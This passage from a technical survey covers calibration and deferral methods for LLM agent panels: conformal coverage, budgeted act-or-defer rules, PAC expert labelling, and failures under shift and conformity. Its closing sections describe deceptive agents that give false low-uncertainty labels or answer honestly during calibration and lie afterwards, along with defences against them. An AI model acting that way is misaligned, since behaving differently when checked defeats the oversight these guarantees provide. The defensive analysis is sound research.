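| Law | 93.8% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Health | 65.8% | 93.0% | 84.8% |
| Engineering | 47.4% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Physics | 12.8% | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Mathematics | 1.8% | 94.6% | 94.9% |

The system is more accurate because it leaves the harder questions to people, as Wang and colleagues point out. The coverage guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance but not to this stopping rule, because a wrong answer could be the only one left in any of the four rounds. The probability that at least one of the four sets misses the correct answer can be as high as 4α, or 20%. Calibrating each round with α = 1.25% would lower this limit to 5%, but the sets would be larger and the system would defer more often.

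Even in a fixed round, coverage does not directly limit the share of actions that are wrong. If the system acts on a share s of all questions, up to α/s of its actions may be wrong. With α = 5%, this is 10% when it acts on half of the questions and 50% when it acts on a tenth.

All three models agreed on a wrong answer at the end of 586 of 4,158 discussions. In 81.9% of these cases, the final set contained more than one option, so the question would have gone to a person. The same was true of 31.9% of the cases where the models agreed on the right answer. In mathematics, only 11.4% of the wrong agreements would have gone to a person. The panel was right about 95% of the time in that subject, so its top answer alone nearly achieved 95% coverage, and most of the shared mistakes fell within the permitted 5%.

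A much simpler rule, which acts when the top average probability is at least 95%, caught 79.4% of the wrong agreements and deferred 26.8% of the correct ones. Conformal prediction therefore hardly improves the choice of when to act. Its advantages are the coverage guarantee and the short list of options it gives the person.

### Setting a budget for wrong actions

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, limit wrong actions directly. The user sets a budget β for the probability that the system acts and is wrong, and the system may stop in any round. It describes the state of the discussion by two numbers, the top average probability and the lead over the second option. It then looks up the k calibration cases in the most similar states and computes

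(share of these cases where the panel was right) − (correction for dissimilar cases) − √( ln(400)/(2k) ).

The last term is a Hoeffding correction for sample size. Its factor of 400 accounts for the four rounds, the three values of k that the system tries (128, 256 and 512) and a failure probability of 3%. The system acts when the highest of the three results passes a threshold. The budget reserves 3 percentage points for a failure of these bounds and 2 for information that the two numbers leave out, and the rest determines the threshold. A budget of 38% leaves 33 points, so the system can act when its estimated lower bound on accuracy is 67%.

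Wang and colleagues prove that wrong actions stay within the budget under four conditions. The calibration cases must be exchangeable with the new one, and the system must compute its answer and the two numbers only from the discussion so far. The correction for dissimilar cases must be large enough, and the two numbers must leave out no more than 2 points of risk when the system acts. Tests can cast doubt on the last two assumptions but cannot confirm them, so this is a weaker kind of guarantee than the coverage of a conformal set.

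| Benchmark | Panel's error rate | Budget | Deferred | Wrong actions, share of all questions | Accuracy when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 15.6% | 3.0% | 96.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 24.5% | 2.3% | 97.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 93.9% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 72.1% | 3.2% | 88.9% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 46.7% | 9.4% | 82.5% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 91.0% | 2.7% | 70.3% |

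Wrong actions stayed far below the budget everywhere. But every budget was larger than the panel's own error rate, so a system that always acted on the final answer would have met all six without calibration. The settings also prevent the system from ever acting with a budget below about 12.6%, because the Hoeffding term lowers the result to 92.4% even if the panel was right in all 512 similar cases. A simple confidence threshold, tuned to act equally often on the first four benchmarks, was about as accurate. Wang and colleagues argue that the benefit lies in setting the rule from a stated budget before deployment.

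### Buying expert labels

In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) study how to label every item in a fixed collection. Expert labels are correct but expensive, so they aim to use as many AI labels as possible while keeping the share of wrong labels in the whole collection at or below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 claims as true or false and gives each label an uncertainty score. It is wrong on 20 of the 600 claims with the lowest uncertainty and on 30 of the next 100. If ε is 5%, the collection may contain 50 errors, so a collector that knew all this could keep 700 AI labels and buy 300 expert ones. In reality, the collector has to estimate where to stop:

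1. It draws a random sample of the items and buys expert labels for them.
2. For each possible uncertainty threshold, it uses the sample to compute an upper bound on the share of wrong labels that would remain if the expert labelled only the items above that threshold. Each bound is valid with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. It finds the lowest threshold at which the bound exceeds ε, and buys expert labels for every item from there up.

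The collector computes many bounds but does not have to add up their failure probabilities, as it would with uniform convergence. Raising the threshold can only add errors, so the true share first exceeds ε at a single point. The method fails only if it passes this point, which requires the bound there to be too low.

Candès and colleagues tested the method with ε = δ = 0.05 and labels from GPT-4o. On its own, the model mislabelled 37.7% of articles by political bias, 24.8% of headlines by their stance on global warming and 18.6% of texts by whether they contained misinformation. With the method, the error rate stayed below 4.6% in at least 95% of runs on each task. The method reduced the number of expert labels needed by 14%, 28% and 18% respectively, so experts still labelled most items. A fixed rule of using expert labels whenever the model's stated uncertainty was at least 10% would have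 left 10.1% of the headlines wrong.

On the articles, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. Using both saved 42%, with a small program that learned from labelled examples which model to trust on each article and how uncertain to be. For numerical labels, Candès and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an interval and used its midpoint as the label and its width as the uncertainty. A panel's combined interval could be used in the same way.

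The guarantee does not require exchangeability, because the collection is fixed and only the collector's sample is random. It also holds when some agents deliberately give false labels with low uncertainty, because these errors appear in the sample in proportion to their number and the collector then asks the expert for more labels. But the collector must draw the sample after all the agents have answered, so that they cannot know which answers the expert will check. The guarantee applies to the collection as a whole and does not cover any particular label or items that arrive later.

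### When calibration stops applying

Conformal guarantees can fail when new cases differ from the calibration cases. If a fifth of the new questions are of a kind absent from calibration, and the panel gets all of those wrong, coverage falls from 90% to 72%. If the change in how common each kind of question is can be measured, the collector can weight the calibration cases to match. Weighting does not help with kinds of questions that the calibration set lacks.

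Agents that complete a task in several steps create such changes themselves, because each action affects what they see next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem and notes that calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for the whole task. Even if each of five steps has 90% coverage, at least one may miss in up to half of all tasks.

Changing the panel can also invalidate the calibration. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) states the exchangeability condition for triples of a question, its answer and the model's predicted probabilities. A new model version or a different setting can change the probabilities while the questions stay the same, so the condition may fail when a provider updates its model without notice. The collector then has to run the new version on the labelled cases.

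Coverage guarantees can also fail when agents see one another's answers after calibration. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated models on answers they gave alone, then showed them the answers of other agents. When those agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. On questions where the model had low confidence, it fell from 87% to 47%. Weighting the calibration cases cannot correct this, because the questions have not changed. Conformal social choice calibrates the whole discussion, so its threshold accounts for the models' usual influence on one another, but not for a deceptive agent that joins after calibration.

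An adversary can exploit this by answering honestly during calibration and lying afterwards. The damage depends on the combining rule. If the collector averaged the ends of the five intervals, one liar could shift the result by far more than the 6-day correction in the repair example. With medians, a lying fifth agent can move each end by at most one day.

The collector can also prepare for such an attack during calibration. For each past case, it scores the worst interval that f lying agents could have produced instead of the panel's actual interval. In the five-agent example, any one agent could raise the median lower end from 13 to at most 14, or reduce the median upper end from 22 to at least 21, so the collector would measure distances from [14, 21]. If up to f agents lie in a new case, the true value is no farther outside the panel's interval than outside the worst-case interval for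 that case, so coverage is still at least 1 − α. This assumes that all agents were honest during calibration and that, without the lies, the new case would have been exchangeable with the old ones. The method produces wider intervals, and its guarantee fails if more than f agents lie.

All of these methods need known answers. Answers to forecasts arrive late, and by then the panel or the questions may have changed. Opinions may have no correct answer. Where people supply the answers, the guarantee covers agreement with their judgement, mistakes included, and Sheng and colleagues warn that biased human ratings lead to biased intervals. For problems that no expert can solve, a collector could calibrate on easier ones, but the panel may be much less reliable on the hard problems, and the calibration set contains no evidence of how much less.
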